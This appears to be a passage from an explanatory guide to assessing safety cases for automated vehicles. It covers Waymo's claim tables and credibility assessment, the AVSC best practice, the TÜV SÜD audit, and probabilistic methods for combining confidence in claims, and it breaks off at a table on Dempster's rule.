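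According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo chose plain language so that its staff could use the documents and keep them up to date. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson had argued that the tree diagrams of Goal Structuring Notation can encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for support for existing beliefs. Waymo's team accepted that tables might encourage it too, and added the last two columns to counter it.

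The limitations column is more useful for grading than the counter-arguments column because it puts a weakness next to the claim it weakens. An assessor who reads the entry above can see at once that nobody has studied Saturday nights. The counter-arguments column is harder to use well. The template has a place there for notes on why the team rejected the alternatives, but a good reason for rejecting crash records doesn't fill the gap in the recordings. Favarò and colleagues also want the column to include reasons why a claim might fail. Objections the team has already answered fit there easily, but unanswered ones belong under limitations, where they should lower the grade.

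The template also puts sub-claims and arguments in the same column. In the entry above, the argument is the words after "because", and a writer could omit them without leaving a cell empty. An assessor therefore has to check that each entry explains why the evidence is enough.

Waymo also tries to reduce bias through its choice of writers. Certified safety experts who had not developed or run the test methods led the team that wrote the case. The people responsible for each method then checked that the writers had described it correctly, and another reviewer looked for bias. This gives some protection against engineers grading their own work, although all the reviewers work within the company.

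### Two sub-claims for each acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion states what would show that a risk is not unreasonable. Waymo attaches at least one to each of its methods for evaluating the vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that form the branches of the safety case. They cover subjects such as cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. Some concern the vehicle's performance, and others whether Waymo has completed a process rigorously.

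The same pair of sub-claims appears under every criterion. One is that the criterion is reasonable, and the other is that the method gives credible evidence that the vehicle or process meets it. Waymo's worked example is collision avoidance testing, which examines how the ADS responds when another road user starts a conflict, for instance by pulling out in front of it. Waymo compares the result with NIEON, a computer model of a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. In this example, the claims are roughly:

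- Claim: "performs at least as well as NIEON across the groups of scenarios and road users" is an explicit criterion for judging how well the driverless service will avoid collisions in conflicts that others start.
- Sub-claim 1: this criterion is reasonable.
- Sub-claim 2: collision avoidance testing gives credible evidence that the ADS meets it.

Separating the sub-claims prevents good test results from hiding a poor standard. NIEON is a demanding benchmark in one respect, because it represents a driver who is never drunk or looking at a phone, as real drivers sometimes are. But if the model braked later than attentive people do, the ADS could beat it and still drive worse than those people. That would undermine the first sub-claim, however many tests the ADS passed. Evidence for that sub-claim has to come from research on people, such as the study of road users' response times that the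 model draws on.

The second sub-claim depends on the scenarios, the simulator and the scoring. Favarò and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that a scenario counts for the ADS when it does better than the benchmark, against it when it does worse, and neither way when the two are even. The comparison covers whether a collision happens and how likely it is to injure someone. Waymo then grades each group of scenarios as a whole, and the minimum passing score differs between groups.

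For example, a group might contain 100 scenarios in which a pedestrian steps into the road, with a score equal to the number of better results minus the number of worse ones. If the ADS avoids ten collisions that an attentive benchmark driver has, but has six that the benchmark driver avoids, the score is +4 and the group may pass. All six pedestrians the ADS hit may have stepped out from behind parked vans. The group's grade can't reveal that pattern, so somebody has to look at the individual failures. Waymo uses other methods to judge single events, and its separate criterion for pedestrians and cyclists requires a qualitative analysis of notable events from all the methods.

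A good score on these tests is also different from a low collision rate in service. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a literature survey, advises assessors to distinguish evidence that a testing campaign can find failures from evidence that supports an estimate of operational risk. To convert the invented score into a collision rate, the developer would need to know how often each of the 100 situations occurs on the road.

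### What one method leaves uncovered

For driving behaviour, Favarò and colleagues locate each criterion on five dimensions, so that an assessor can see which risks a method addresses. Collision avoidance testing covers a limited part of that space:

| Dimension | Range | Covered by collision avoidance testing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Low to high | Low to potentially high, with weaker evidence at the high end |
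| Role in the conflict | Starting it or responding to it | Responding |
| Capability | Obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts, avoiding collisions | Avoiding collisions |
| Condition of the ADS | Normal or degraded | Normal |
| Level of aggregation | Single events or many events together | Many events together |

These tests provide no evidence about how often the vehicle starts a conflict, for example by swerving into a cyclist's path. They also provide none about C3 of the crossing case, which concerns faults in the sensors and brakes. Other methods have to cover those areas. When several methods cover the same area, Waymo treats their agreement as a reason for more confidence, which is justified to the extent that the methods make different mistakes.

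An assessor can use the five dimensions to find gaps in the evidence, but needs other knowledge to judge whether the list of dimensions is complete. Favarò and colleagues call the dimensions a baseline drawn from experience, and state that the approach assumes developers can identify a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards.

### The Case Credibility Assessment

Waymo developed its Case Credibility Assessment before it wrote the formal safety case, and used it to decide what the tables should contain. The assessment works down from the claims and up from the evidence, and also checks what the company does in practice.

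The assessor judges the argument's credibility from the top down. For each criterion, the assessor checks whether Waymo chose a suitable indicator and can justify the target. The assessor then examines all the criteria together, looking for fallacies and checking that each criterion contributes to the top-level goal. In the crossing case, a reviewer would at this point raise the possibility of a police officer waving people across against the lights, or a faulty vehicle stopping on the crossing.

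Waymo judges the credibility of the evidence from the bottom up. Credibility has two parts, confidence and coverage. Favarò and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the validity and robustness of the evidence that a method produces, which is narrower than the usual sense of confidence in a claim. It includes technical rigour, such as sound engineering in the tests, and procedural rigour, such as carrying out the process consistently. Coverage is whether the analysis is broad enough and represents the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

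The recordings behind C2 show why rigour and coverage need separate grades. Engineers may have calibrated every camera, labelled every pedestrian correctly and followed the same procedure each morning. That would merit a high grade for rigour, but the recordings would still have poor coverage.

The check on implementation tests whether the safety case still describes what people at the company do. It draws on internal audits, self-assessments and experience with the fleet, and Waymo revises the safety case when these reveal a problem. For example, if a procedure requires new recordings whenever the city moves a crossing, an audit might find that nobody has made any for a year. Favarò and colleagues built the case from methods already in use partly because an argument devised separately might describe work that nobody does. As a result, the argument's level of detail varies with the maturity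 of each method.

The 2023 paper describes these qualities but gives no scale for them. An assessor could use it to explain why the evidence for C2 is weak, but two assessors would have no common way to record how weak it is.

### Scores for claims and for evidence

*Assessing a Safety Case* provides scoring tables for the bottom-up part of the assessment. Schnelle and colleagues score the support for each claim in two domains, procedural (whether the developer has formally specified a process) and implementation (whether the developer can demonstrate that people apply it). They score the status of each piece of evidence separately from the support for the claims.

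For C2, procedural support might come from a written procedure that requires engineers to record every crossing at all hours of the week, choose scenarios by a stated rule and repeat the work when the roads change. Implementation support might come from logs and scenario files showing that they did this for the current release. If the logs cover only weekday mornings, the procedure is sound but the engineers did not follow it, and the company should have them record the missing hours. If the logs cover the whole week but nobody wrote the procedure down, the current scenarios may be excellent, but the next team could easily do worse, so the company needs to document what its engineers did. A single "medium" for C2 would not show which of these problems the company has.

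Scoring the evidence separately is useful because one document can support several claims. In ordinary engineering use, a document's status is its condition, such as whether it is finished and up to date. A signed, current report on the simulator's brakes could still give no support to C2, while a rough draft about the district's nightlife could be highly relevant to C2 but too unfinished to rely on. With separate scores, the company can tell whether it needs to finish a document or find a different one.

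Procedural and implementation support are closer to the attributes of evidence used by Nair and colleagues than to the probability that a claim is true. A team could specify its collision avoidance tests well and run them exactly as specified, only to find that the vehicle does worse than NIEON. The vehicle would then have failed the criterion, but scores for the process alone would not reflect that.

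Favarò and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that a separate readiness review uses the results of each method to decide whether a particular release may go on the road. The safety case documents the methods, explains why they are suitable and tests whether people apply them properly. Process scores suit that purpose and are misleading only if a reader takes them for grades of the vehicle.

Even for that purpose, a process can be well specified and faithfully applied but still be wrong. If the written procedure for C2 told engineers to record only on weekday mornings, perfect logs would show that they had followed it. Somebody still has to judge whether the procedure is good enough to support the claim. Schnelle and colleagues accept that their scheme is not conclusive on its own and call it a starting point for the full Case Credibility Assessment, which includes the top-down examination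 of the argument.

### From scores to decisions

Schnelle and colleagues evaluate the support for claims both individually and in aggregate, and they report the results mainly to help the company decide what to improve. A simple count can serve that purpose. If 20 of 200 claims in a hypothetical case lacked implementation support, and 15 of the 20 concerned cybersecurity, managers would know that cybersecurity needed the most work. But the count would be a poor grade for the whole case, because if C2 were among the 20, the argument about crossings would fail even if the other 180 claims had excellent support.

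Waymo relies on judgement to combine the results from the twelve criteria in its readiness review, whereas methods that propagate probabilities calculate a grade for the top claim from the grades below it. Favarò and colleagues call this a "qualitative aggregation" and write in the 2025 paper that developers cannot yet add up all the risks from such different sources of harm in a fully quantitative way. The person responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. No criterion formally takes precedence, although in practice some carry more weight, and Waymo often introduces new ones for information only. A single event can still block a deployment, and has done so.

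The argument for judgement is that results such as a collision rate per million miles, a list of unresolved software bugs and a cybersecurity assessment have no common unit, so a formula that combined them would need weights that nobody knows how to justify. But two boards using judgement could read the same twelve reports and reach different decisions, and an outsider could not easily tell which board was wrong. Waymo limits the board's discretion somewhat by setting or reconfirming its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result. However, the 2025 paper omits the targets, so readers cannot check how demanding they are.

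Waymo's Safety Board can also approve a release with limits on the conditions in which it may drive, its total mileage, the share of that mileage in each city and the speed of the rollout. If there are doubts about dense fog, for example, the board can bar the release from driving in it. The developer then makes a narrower claim that the existing evidence supports better. Limiting the mileage, by contrast, reduces the number of people exposed to any remaining fault but does not add evidence that the fault is absent.

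People probably score claims more honestly when the scores are used for internal improvement. An engineer who reports weak support for a claim may receive time and money to strengthen that support. If the same score decided whether a regulator allowed the service to operate, people throughout the company would have a reason to inflate it. Regulators using such scores would therefore need to check a sample of them against the evidence, much as Euro NCAP checks predicted test results on a real car.

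### The consortium's best practice

Waymo's scheme is one of several recent attempts to make the assessment of safety cases more systematic. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) considers such methods underdeveloped given how much effort companies have put into writing the cases. Wagner's own method compares a developer's arguments with safety cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and evaluates the quality of the evidence separately. Wagner has used it on cases from several developers. The comparison can reveal an argument that the developer's staff never thought of, which scoring the existing claims could not do. It is less helpful when a vehicle or service differs from anything in the reviewed cases.

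On 14 October 2025, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2025) published AVSC-D-04-2025, a 21-page industry best practice on assessing safety case claims supported by evidence. It offers principles, criteria and examples to help organisations find gaps, evaluate uncertainties and carry out repeatable assessments. In an interview for PAVEcast's *Substantiating Safety*, the consortium's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, discussed the importance of linking evidence clearly to claims and the need for more consistency in how companies evaluate safety.

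AVSC is a programme of SAE's industry arm, and its members are mostly companies that develop automated vehicles. Blanco (2025) listed Waymo as a member in February 2025, along with Aurora, Zoox, General Motors and others. Waymo had published its own scoring scheme four months before the best practice appeared, and one of its safety managers said in 2024 that the company had spent years informing industry best practices (Waymo, 2024). Waymo therefore probably influenced the best practice. That would be normal for an industry standard and would bring in useful experience, but it would also make Waymo's agreement with the best practice weaker evidence than agreement with a standard written by outsiders.

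### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors examined how Waymo manages and assesses the safety case. They reviewed its policies on creating claims, identifying evidence and running the programme, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the programme follows all the guidance in the AVSC best practice and satisfies ISO 15026-2. A separate audit, which included a multi-day visit, covered the remote assistance programme.

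Outside auditors can find things that internal reviewers miss or prefer not to mention, and interviews can show whether employees know their company's written procedures. The audit therefore gives some reason to believe that Waymo maintains its safety case in an orderly way. In the terms of *Assessing a Safety Case*, it is evidence of both procedural and implementation support for the programme itself.

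It gives much less reason to believe any particular claim about the vehicle. Favarò and colleagues had themselves warned in 2023 that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS". ISO 15026-2 sets no level of quality for the argument or the evidence. A company could also follow good guidance on assessment and correctly conclude that several of its claims have poor support. Waymo announced no scores for individual claims and did not report that TÜV SÜD had rerun tests or judged the remaining risk acceptable.

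Evidence about the vehicle has to come from sources other than an audit of documents and interviews. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million autonomous miles, in which Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is strong evidence about how the service performed over those miles, but it could not show whether Waymo would notice that its next release was worse before putting it on the road. A well-run safety case is supposed to help Waymo catch such a problem in time.

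The difference matters to a regulator who wants to rely on an audit. In its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, asks whether a company's driverless service has passed a safety case audit by competent and independent auditors. To answer yes, the regulator would need more than an audit of the programme. The auditors would have to read the case itself, trace individual claims to their evidence and judge whether that evidence was good enough.

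## How do probabilities combine on the way up to the top claim?

Waymo's Safety Board combines its results by judgement. A developer who grades claims with probabilities can instead calculate the top claim's probability, which is called propagation. The laws of probability limit the parent claim's probability, but its exact value also depends on how the sub-claims are related.

### When the parent needs every sub-claim

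Suppose an assessor of the invented crossing case assigns probabilities of 0.95 to C1 (the vehicle passes the scenarios), 0.90 to C2 (the scenarios represent the district) and 0.90 to C3 (faults lead to a safe stop). The argument needs all three claims to be true, so we need to find the probability that they all are, leaving aside any doubt about the argument itself.

Of 100 equally likely states of the world, all consistent with what the assessor knows, suppose C1 is false in 5, C2 in 10 and C3 in 10. If no two claims are ever false together, 25 states contain a false claim and 75 do not. If the false claims overlap as much as possible, C2 and C3 are false in the same 10 states, which include the 5 where C1 is false, so 90 states contain no false claim. The probability that all three claims are true therefore lies between 0.75 and 0.90, however the claims are related.

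To get a single figure, the assessor needs the chain rule:

P(C1 and C2 and C3) = P(C1) × P(C2 | C1) × P(C3 | C1 and C2)

If the claims are independent, learning that one is true does not change the probability of the others, so the assessor can multiply the three grades. In the table, the doubt about a claim is one minus its grade.

| Rule | Formula | What it requires | Crossing case |
|---|---|---|---|
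| Sum of doubts | 1 minus the sum of the doubts, or 0 if that is negative | Nothing; it is a lower bound | 0.75 |
| Product | The grades multiplied together | Independence | 0.77 |
| Minimum | The lowest grade | Nothing; it is an upper bound | 0.90 |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the sum of doubts and the product to a safety case about cyberattacks. They write that both rules assume independence, but the sum of doubts does not. It gives a lower bound that holds under any dependence and is exact when no two claims can be false together. An assessor who doesn't know how C1, C2 and C3 are related can still rely on 0.75 as a lower bound.

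In practice, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the same people and budget often support several claims. A hurried team may both validate the simulator badly and choose the scenarios badly. Failures then tend to occur together, so the probability that all the claims hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If the probability of C2 rose to 0.92 given C1, and that of C3 rose to 0.95 given both, the chain rule would give a joint probability of 0.83.

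Sometimes the claims are worded so that they already account for their dependence on one another. The cyberattack case has three sub-claims: monitoring detects a new kind of attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days of detection, and the developer takes the system offline within a day of the top claim becoming false. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the later claims assume the earlier steps succeeded, so their grades are already the conditional probabilities in the chain rule. Multiplying the grades (0.48, 0.81 and 0.56) therefore gives the correct combined probability, 0.22, without assuming independence.

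### Doubt about the inference

The step from the sub-claims to the top claim adds its own doubt, such as the one about the police officer who directs pedestrians. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that C1, C2 and C3 together are enough to support the top claim. If this doubt is independent of the others, confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.69. Adding the doubts gives a lower bound of 0.65, and the upper bound stays at 0.90.

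Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by confidence in the conditions on which the step depends, as they do for evidence. They record these conditions in a "sideclaim". In their example, a sub-claim has a grade of 0.8, the inference keeps 95 per cent of that confidence, and the sideclaim has a grade of 0.9, so the parent's grade is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684.

If confidence in an inference is close to zero, multiplication makes confidence in the resulting claim close to zero too, which some other methods fail to do. The NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway altered the worked examples of twelve published methods to see whether the results stayed plausible. In one example, described by Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90 to 86 per cent. Multiplication would have reduced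 it to almost zero.

The crossing case's 0.69 is the probability that the argument succeeds, meaning that its sub-claims are true and are enough to establish the top claim. The vehicle could be safe even if the argument fails. For example, it might yield correctly on Saturday nights even though none were recorded. The probability of the top claim is therefore at least 0.69, and the remaining 0.31 is only an upper limit on the probability that the vehicle is unsafe. For the same reason, the minimum rule limits confidence in the argument but doesn't limit confidence that the vehicle is safe.

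### Why long arguments score low

Confidence calculated this way falls quickly as an argument grows. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calculated that ten claims graded 0.99 give a top claim of about 0.90, whether by multiplying the grades or adding the doubts. A hundred such claims give 0.37 by multiplying the grades and zero by adding the doubts. The last column below shows the grade every claim would need for a product of 0.95.

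| Claims, each graded 0.99 | Sum of doubts | Product | Grade needed for a product of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.9990 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.9995 |

Real cases are at the bottom of this table. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) counted the parts of six published arguments and found an average of 110 pieces of evidence. If the top claim needed all 110 and each deserved 0.99 confidence, the product would be 0.33. Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of only seven components to reach 95 per cent overall, and doubted that anyone could justify such grades for claims about future events.

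Some of this decline comes from the length of the argument. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent claims and each has a one in a hundred chance of being false, at least one of them is probably false. A better formula can't remove that doubt, and a developer can only reduce it by strengthening the evidence or finding an argument that needs fewer claims.

But careless grading can also cause the decline. Suppose an assessor gives 0.90 to the claim that the scenarios represent all ten types of crossing in the district, then splits it into one claim per type. If the ten claims are independent, each needs a grade of about 0.99 to be consistent with the original 0.90. If the assessor gives each one 0.95 instead, the combined grade is about 0.60. The evidence is the same, so at least one of the two assessments is wrong. It could be the original one, since an assessor can easily miss small doubts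 when grading a claim as a whole.

Barrett and colleagues object that more thorough cases tend to score lower, because every additional claim brings some doubt. This happens if the assessor forgets to revise the grade for the inference. Suppose the developer of the crossing case adds a claim, C4, that the vehicle obeys police officers, and the assessor grades it 0.95. With the inference still at 0.90, confidence drops from 0.69 to 0.66. But C4 addresses one of the reasons for doubting the inference. If that justifies raising the inference's grade to 0.97, confidence rises to 0.71.

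Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended the product of probabilities and the sum of doubts for general use, but no longer do, because the results are always very low and barely reflect the argument's structure. When a claim divides into separate cases, they now prefer a weighted average. In their example, 60 per cent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 per cent from another alone and 10 per cent from everything else. The corresponding grades are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, which give a weighted average of 0.905. Multiplying this by 0.99, the grade for the sideclaim that the division is complete and without overlaps, lowers it to 0.896.

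An average of this kind does not shrink as the number of cases grows. It is appropriate when exactly one of the cases will occur and the parent claim concerns only that occurrence, such as the vehicle's next encounter with a pedestrian. But if the parent claim is that the developer has controlled every hazard, all three sub-claims have to be true, and the product is only 0.68. The top claim of a safety case is usually of this second kind. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against the worst errors by requiring reviewers to reject any argument with an unconvincing sub-claim before anyone calculates, but the average is still not the probability that every sub-claim is true.

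The same arithmetic helps show where a developer can accept weaker evidence. Rushby starts with ten claims at 0.99 and lowers one of them to 0.5, which gives 0.41 under the sum of doubts and 0.46 under the product. Lowering all ten to 0.95 gives 0.50 and 0.60. He concludes that the weakest claim dominates the result and that it is better to weaken the evidence a little everywhere than a lot in one place. His comparison partly reflects the figures he chose. If the single claim had fallen to 0.6, the sum of doubts would have given 0.51, slightly better than weakening all ten. Only the total doubt matters under the sum of doubts, while the product mildly favours spreading it evenly.

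### Separate lines of support

Sometimes either of two lines of support would be enough to establish a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports it with a grade of 0.95, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, supports it with 0.90. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong with a probability of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, and confidence rises to 0.995. This is the product of doubts:

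doubt about the parent = doubt about line 1 × doubt about line 2

In the crossing case, the developer could support C2 with footage from the city's street cameras as well as the vehicle recordings. If the footage alone justified 0.80 confidence in C2 and its errors were independent of those in the recordings, confidence in C2 would rise from 0.90 to 0.98. The product for C1, C2 and C3 would rise from 0.77 to 0.84.

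Now suppose the same software labelled the pedestrians in both sets of images, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it misses people in dark clothing so often that neither set is usable as evidence. That 5 per cent is part of the doubt about each line. If the software works, the remaining doubts are about 0.053 for the recordings and 0.158 for the street cameras, and their product is 0.008. Confidence in C2 is then 0.95 × 0.992, or 0.94. If the chance of this shared flaw were 10 per cent, it would account for all the doubt about the recordings, and adding the street cameras would leave confidence in C2 at 0.90. Confidence cannot exceed the probability that the shared assumption holds, however many lines that depend on it the developer adds.

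Bloomfield and Rushby show that two lines graded 0.49 combine to 0.74 if they are independent, but to anything from 0.49 to 0.98 if their relationship is unknown. They therefore add a sideclaim that the lines are diverse and independent. Grading this sideclaim at 0.90 lowers their combined grade for testing and static analysis from 0.995 to about 0.895. They take this as a sign that diversity adds little when its independence is doubtful. But testing alone achieved 0.95, and static analysis cannot make good test results worse. If the sideclaim concerns only independence, testing still provides 0.95 when the sideclaim is false, so the combined grade should be at least 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.99.

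The product of doubts can also count an assessor's prior belief twice. A pass from the weaker simulator B raised a prior of 0.5 to only 0.58. If a closed-course test has the same error rates but errs independently, passes from both give 0.65 by Bayes' rule. The product of doubts gives 0.82, because each 0.58 comes mostly from the prior. It would give 0.75 even for two worthless tests that each left the assessor at 0.5. The product of doubts is safe when each line of evidence is nearly conclusive alone. For weak evidence, an assessor should apply Bayes' rule to the error rates instead.

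### The Bayesian network of Hobbs and Lloyd

A Bayesian network is a diagram of statements joined by arrows. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it. Hobbs and Lloyd used these networks to represent the argument of a safety case in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation* (2012). As Diemert and Weber describe the method, the assessor first gives each piece of evidence at the bottom a probability. For each step above, the assessor chooses how the lower claims combine and sets the parameters that determine the table.

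The choice is between noisy-AND, for a parent that needs all its sub-claims, and noisy-OR, for a parent that any one of them can support. "Noisy" means that the relationship need not be strict. In a noisy-AND, a link weight states how much belief in the parent falls if one sub-claim alone is false. Leakage is the probability that the parent is false even though all the sub-claims are true, so it expresses doubt about the inference. In the usual form of noisy-AND, the probability of the parent is

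(1 − leakage) × (1 − w) for each false sub-claim,

where w is the link weight of that sub-claim.

For the crossing case, suppose the leakage is 0.10. The assessor gives C1 a weight of 0.9, because a vehicle that fails the scenarios will probably fail on the street. C2 gets only 0.6, because the vehicle may yield well even if the scenarios are unrepresentative, and C3 gets 0.8. If only C2 is false, the top claim has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The full table has eight rows:

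| False sub-claims | Probability of this combination | Probability of the top claim | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7695 | 0.90 | 0.6926 |
| C1 | 0.0405 | 0.09 | 0.0036 |
| C2 | 0.0855 | 0.36 | 0.0308 |
| C3 | 0.0855 | 0.18 | 0.0154 |
| C1 and C2 | 0.0045 | 0.036 | 0.0002 |
| C1 and C3 | 0.0045 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| C2 and C3 | 0.0095 | 0.072 | 0.0007 |
| All three | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.0000 |

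The last column adds up to 0.74. The earlier calculation gave 0.69, which is the first row alone, because it left out the cases where the vehicle is safe even though part of the argument is wrong. If every link weight were 1, the other rows would add nothing and the network would give the same result as the product rule.

In a noisy-OR, leakage is the probability that the parent is true even if none of the lines below it holds, and each line that does hold removes a share of the remaining doubt. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, give the formula:

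P(parent) = 1 − (1 − leakage) × (1 − w) for each true line

The two lines for C2 have beliefs of 0.90 and 0.80. If both have a link weight of 0.9 and the leakage is 0.05, the table gives C2 a probability of 0.05 when neither line holds, 0.905 when one does and 0.99 when both do. Weighting these values by the probability of each combination gives 0.95, a little below the 0.98 from the product of doubts. Guiochet and colleagues, who represent ignorance separately from disbelief, leave leakage out. Leakage makes sense for a plain probability, because a claim can be true even if nobody has produced good support for it.

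The weights are hard to justify. An assessor has to judge how probable it is that the vehicle yields safely if the scenarios are known to be unrepresentative, and little evidence bears directly on that. High weights can also hide a failure in the argument. If the assessor of the crossing case learned that C2 was definitely false, the network would still give the top claim a probability of 0.32, although the argument for it would no longer hold.

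Networks are most useful where several claims depend on the same thing. Bloomfield and Rushby model software and the oracle that judges its tests, when engineers derive both from one specification. An error in the specification can then produce faulty software and an oracle that accepts the fault. For an automated vehicle, a specification might wrongly require pedestrians to wait for the car, and the tests would then pass a car that drove on. Arrows from the specification to the software and to the oracle represent this shared cause, which is left out when the claims' probabilities are simply multiplied.

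Bloomfield and Rushby report a 33 per cent probability that incorrect software passes the tests in their model. Their own table rules this out, because it gives 5 per cent with a correct oracle and 30 per cent with a bad one, and any mixture of the two must lie between these figures. The printed values give about 14 per cent. If engineers begin testing only after judging the specification to be testable, the probability falls to about 8 per cent, not the 13 per cent reported. The improvement they describe is therefore real, but the error shows how easily a wrong number can pass unnoticed when software does the calculation. They invented the inputs and value the network mainly for exploring how claims affect one another.

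### Requiring every premise to hold

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, also use a Bayesian network, but they avoid having to estimate what happens when a premise is false. They count only the case in which every premise is true and the inference is sound. Their formula for a lower limit on belief in a conclusion is

belief in the conclusion ≥ fit × belief in the inference rule × belief in premise 1 × … × belief in premise n

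"Fit" is the probability that the conclusion follows when the premises and the rule hold. It is 1 if the premises are the kind the rule requires, and close to 0 if required evidence is missing or contradicts the claim. Belief in the rule is 1 if the rule follows logically from the stated definitions or comes from a standard the case claims to comply with. Nešić and colleagues take the existence and content of a test report as given. They treat doubts about the tools and staff as separate premises, and lower belief in the rule when they doubt that passing the tests establishes the claim.

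The formula assumes that the premises are independent given the evidence, so its result is not always a lower limit. If no two of C1, C2 and C3 could be false together, the probability that all three are true would be 0.75, below the 0.77 that multiplication gives. Only subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives a guaranteed minimum.

Nešić and colleagues tested the model on an argument that Graydon and Holloway had used. In this argument, a system is acceptably safe because engineers have found the significant hazards and dealt with each of them. The researchers set belief in the rules for review, testing and formal verification (a mathematical proof about the software) at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 respectively, and belief in four premises about tools and staff at 0.99. They then made the changes that had produced implausible results with other methods.

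| Version of the argument | Belief in the top claim |
|---|---|
| Two hazards, all evidence present | 0.81 |
| Two hazards, evidence for one missing | 0.08 |
| Twenty hazards, all evidence present | 0.56 |
| Twenty hazards, evidence for one missing | 0.057 |
| Twenty hazards, very low belief that the list is complete | 0.063 |

A single missing piece of evidence reduces belief in the top claim by about nine-tenths, whether there are two hazards or twenty. This is consistent with the argument, in which the system counts as safe only if engineers have dealt with every hazard. Small differences in the evidence also add up. In another version with twenty hazards, belief was 0.60 when the evidence for 13 of them had a value of 0.99, and 0.19 when most of those 13 values were 0.90 instead.

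The results show that multiplication responds sensibly to changes in the structure of an argument, but not that 0.81 is accurate, because Nešić and colleagues chose the inputs to match the value of about 0.8 in the earlier study. They consider the fall from 0.81 to 0.56 realistic, because a system with twenty imperfectly controlled hazards deserves less confidence than one with two. This reasoning holds when the two figures describe different systems. If engineers find 18 more hazards in the same system, the system has not become more dangerous, and the 0.81 was too high because it relied on an incomplete list. The engineers should have been less confident that the list was complete before the discovery, and should be more confident after it.

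This also makes it difficult to set a threshold. A company that required 0.80 would accept the argument with two hazards and reject the one with twenty, although both have all their evidence. Nešić and colleagues accept that the threshold has to depend on the size of the argument and the stage of development. They suggest deriving it from the safety case of a system known to be safe, but the developer of a new kind of vehicle may have no such system.

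The numbers can be less accurate when they are used only to decide what to improve. Nešić and colleagues use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change in each belief would change belief in the top claim. Under the product rule, a given increase helps most where the grade is lowest. In the crossing case, with the doubt about the inference included, raising C2 from 0.90 to 0.95 increases overall confidence from 0.69 to 0.73. Raising C1 from 0.95 to 1.00 would help almost as much, but no amount of testing can make C1 certain. A few weeks of Saturday-night recordings might well be enough to raise C2 to 0.95.

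## How can a grade show ignorance as well as belief?

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Suppose two assessors of the invented crossing case both give 0.5 to C2, the claim that the scenarios represent the district's crossings. One compared the scenarios with 50 street scenes and found a match for 25 of them. The other has no data and chose 0.5 because it favours neither answer. From the grade alone, the developer can't tell whether it needs to write new scenarios, as in the first assessment, or collect data, as in the second.

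Several methods therefore divide a grade into parts, so that a lack of evidence has its own figure or its own word.

### Belief and plausibility

Most of these methods are based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976. For a claim that must be either true or false, an assessor can divide one unit of "belief mass" among "true", "false" and "true or false". The mass on "true or false" commits the assessor to neither. In an example from Guiochet and colleagues, someone observing an indicator light might assign 0.2 to "on" and 0.5 to "off", and leave 0.3 uncommitted.

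*A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* defines belief in a statement as the total mass on everything that implies it. Plausibility is one minus the belief that the statement is false. For the observer, the statement that the light is on therefore has a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.5. The difference between the two is the uncommitted mass. An assessor who found matches for half of the street scenes could give C2 a belief and a plausibility of about 0.5. An assessor with no data would give it a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

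When Guiochet and colleagues applied the theory to safety cases in 2015, they assumed that no piece of evidence could be false. Disbelief was therefore always zero, and each grade had only two parts, confidence and uncertainty. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it means a grade can't distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. A report that the vehicle drove through an occupied crossing could lower confidence only to zero, which is also the grade when there is no report.

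### Dempster's rule and conflicting evidence

Dempster's rule combines independent sources of evidence about the same claim. Suppose an assessor has two sources for C2. Visits to the district justify a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.1, with 0.1 uncommitted. Footage from street cameras justifies 0.7 and 0.1, with 0.2 uncommitted. The rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other:

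| | Cameras: true (0.7) | Cameras: false (0.1) | Cameras: uncommitted (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
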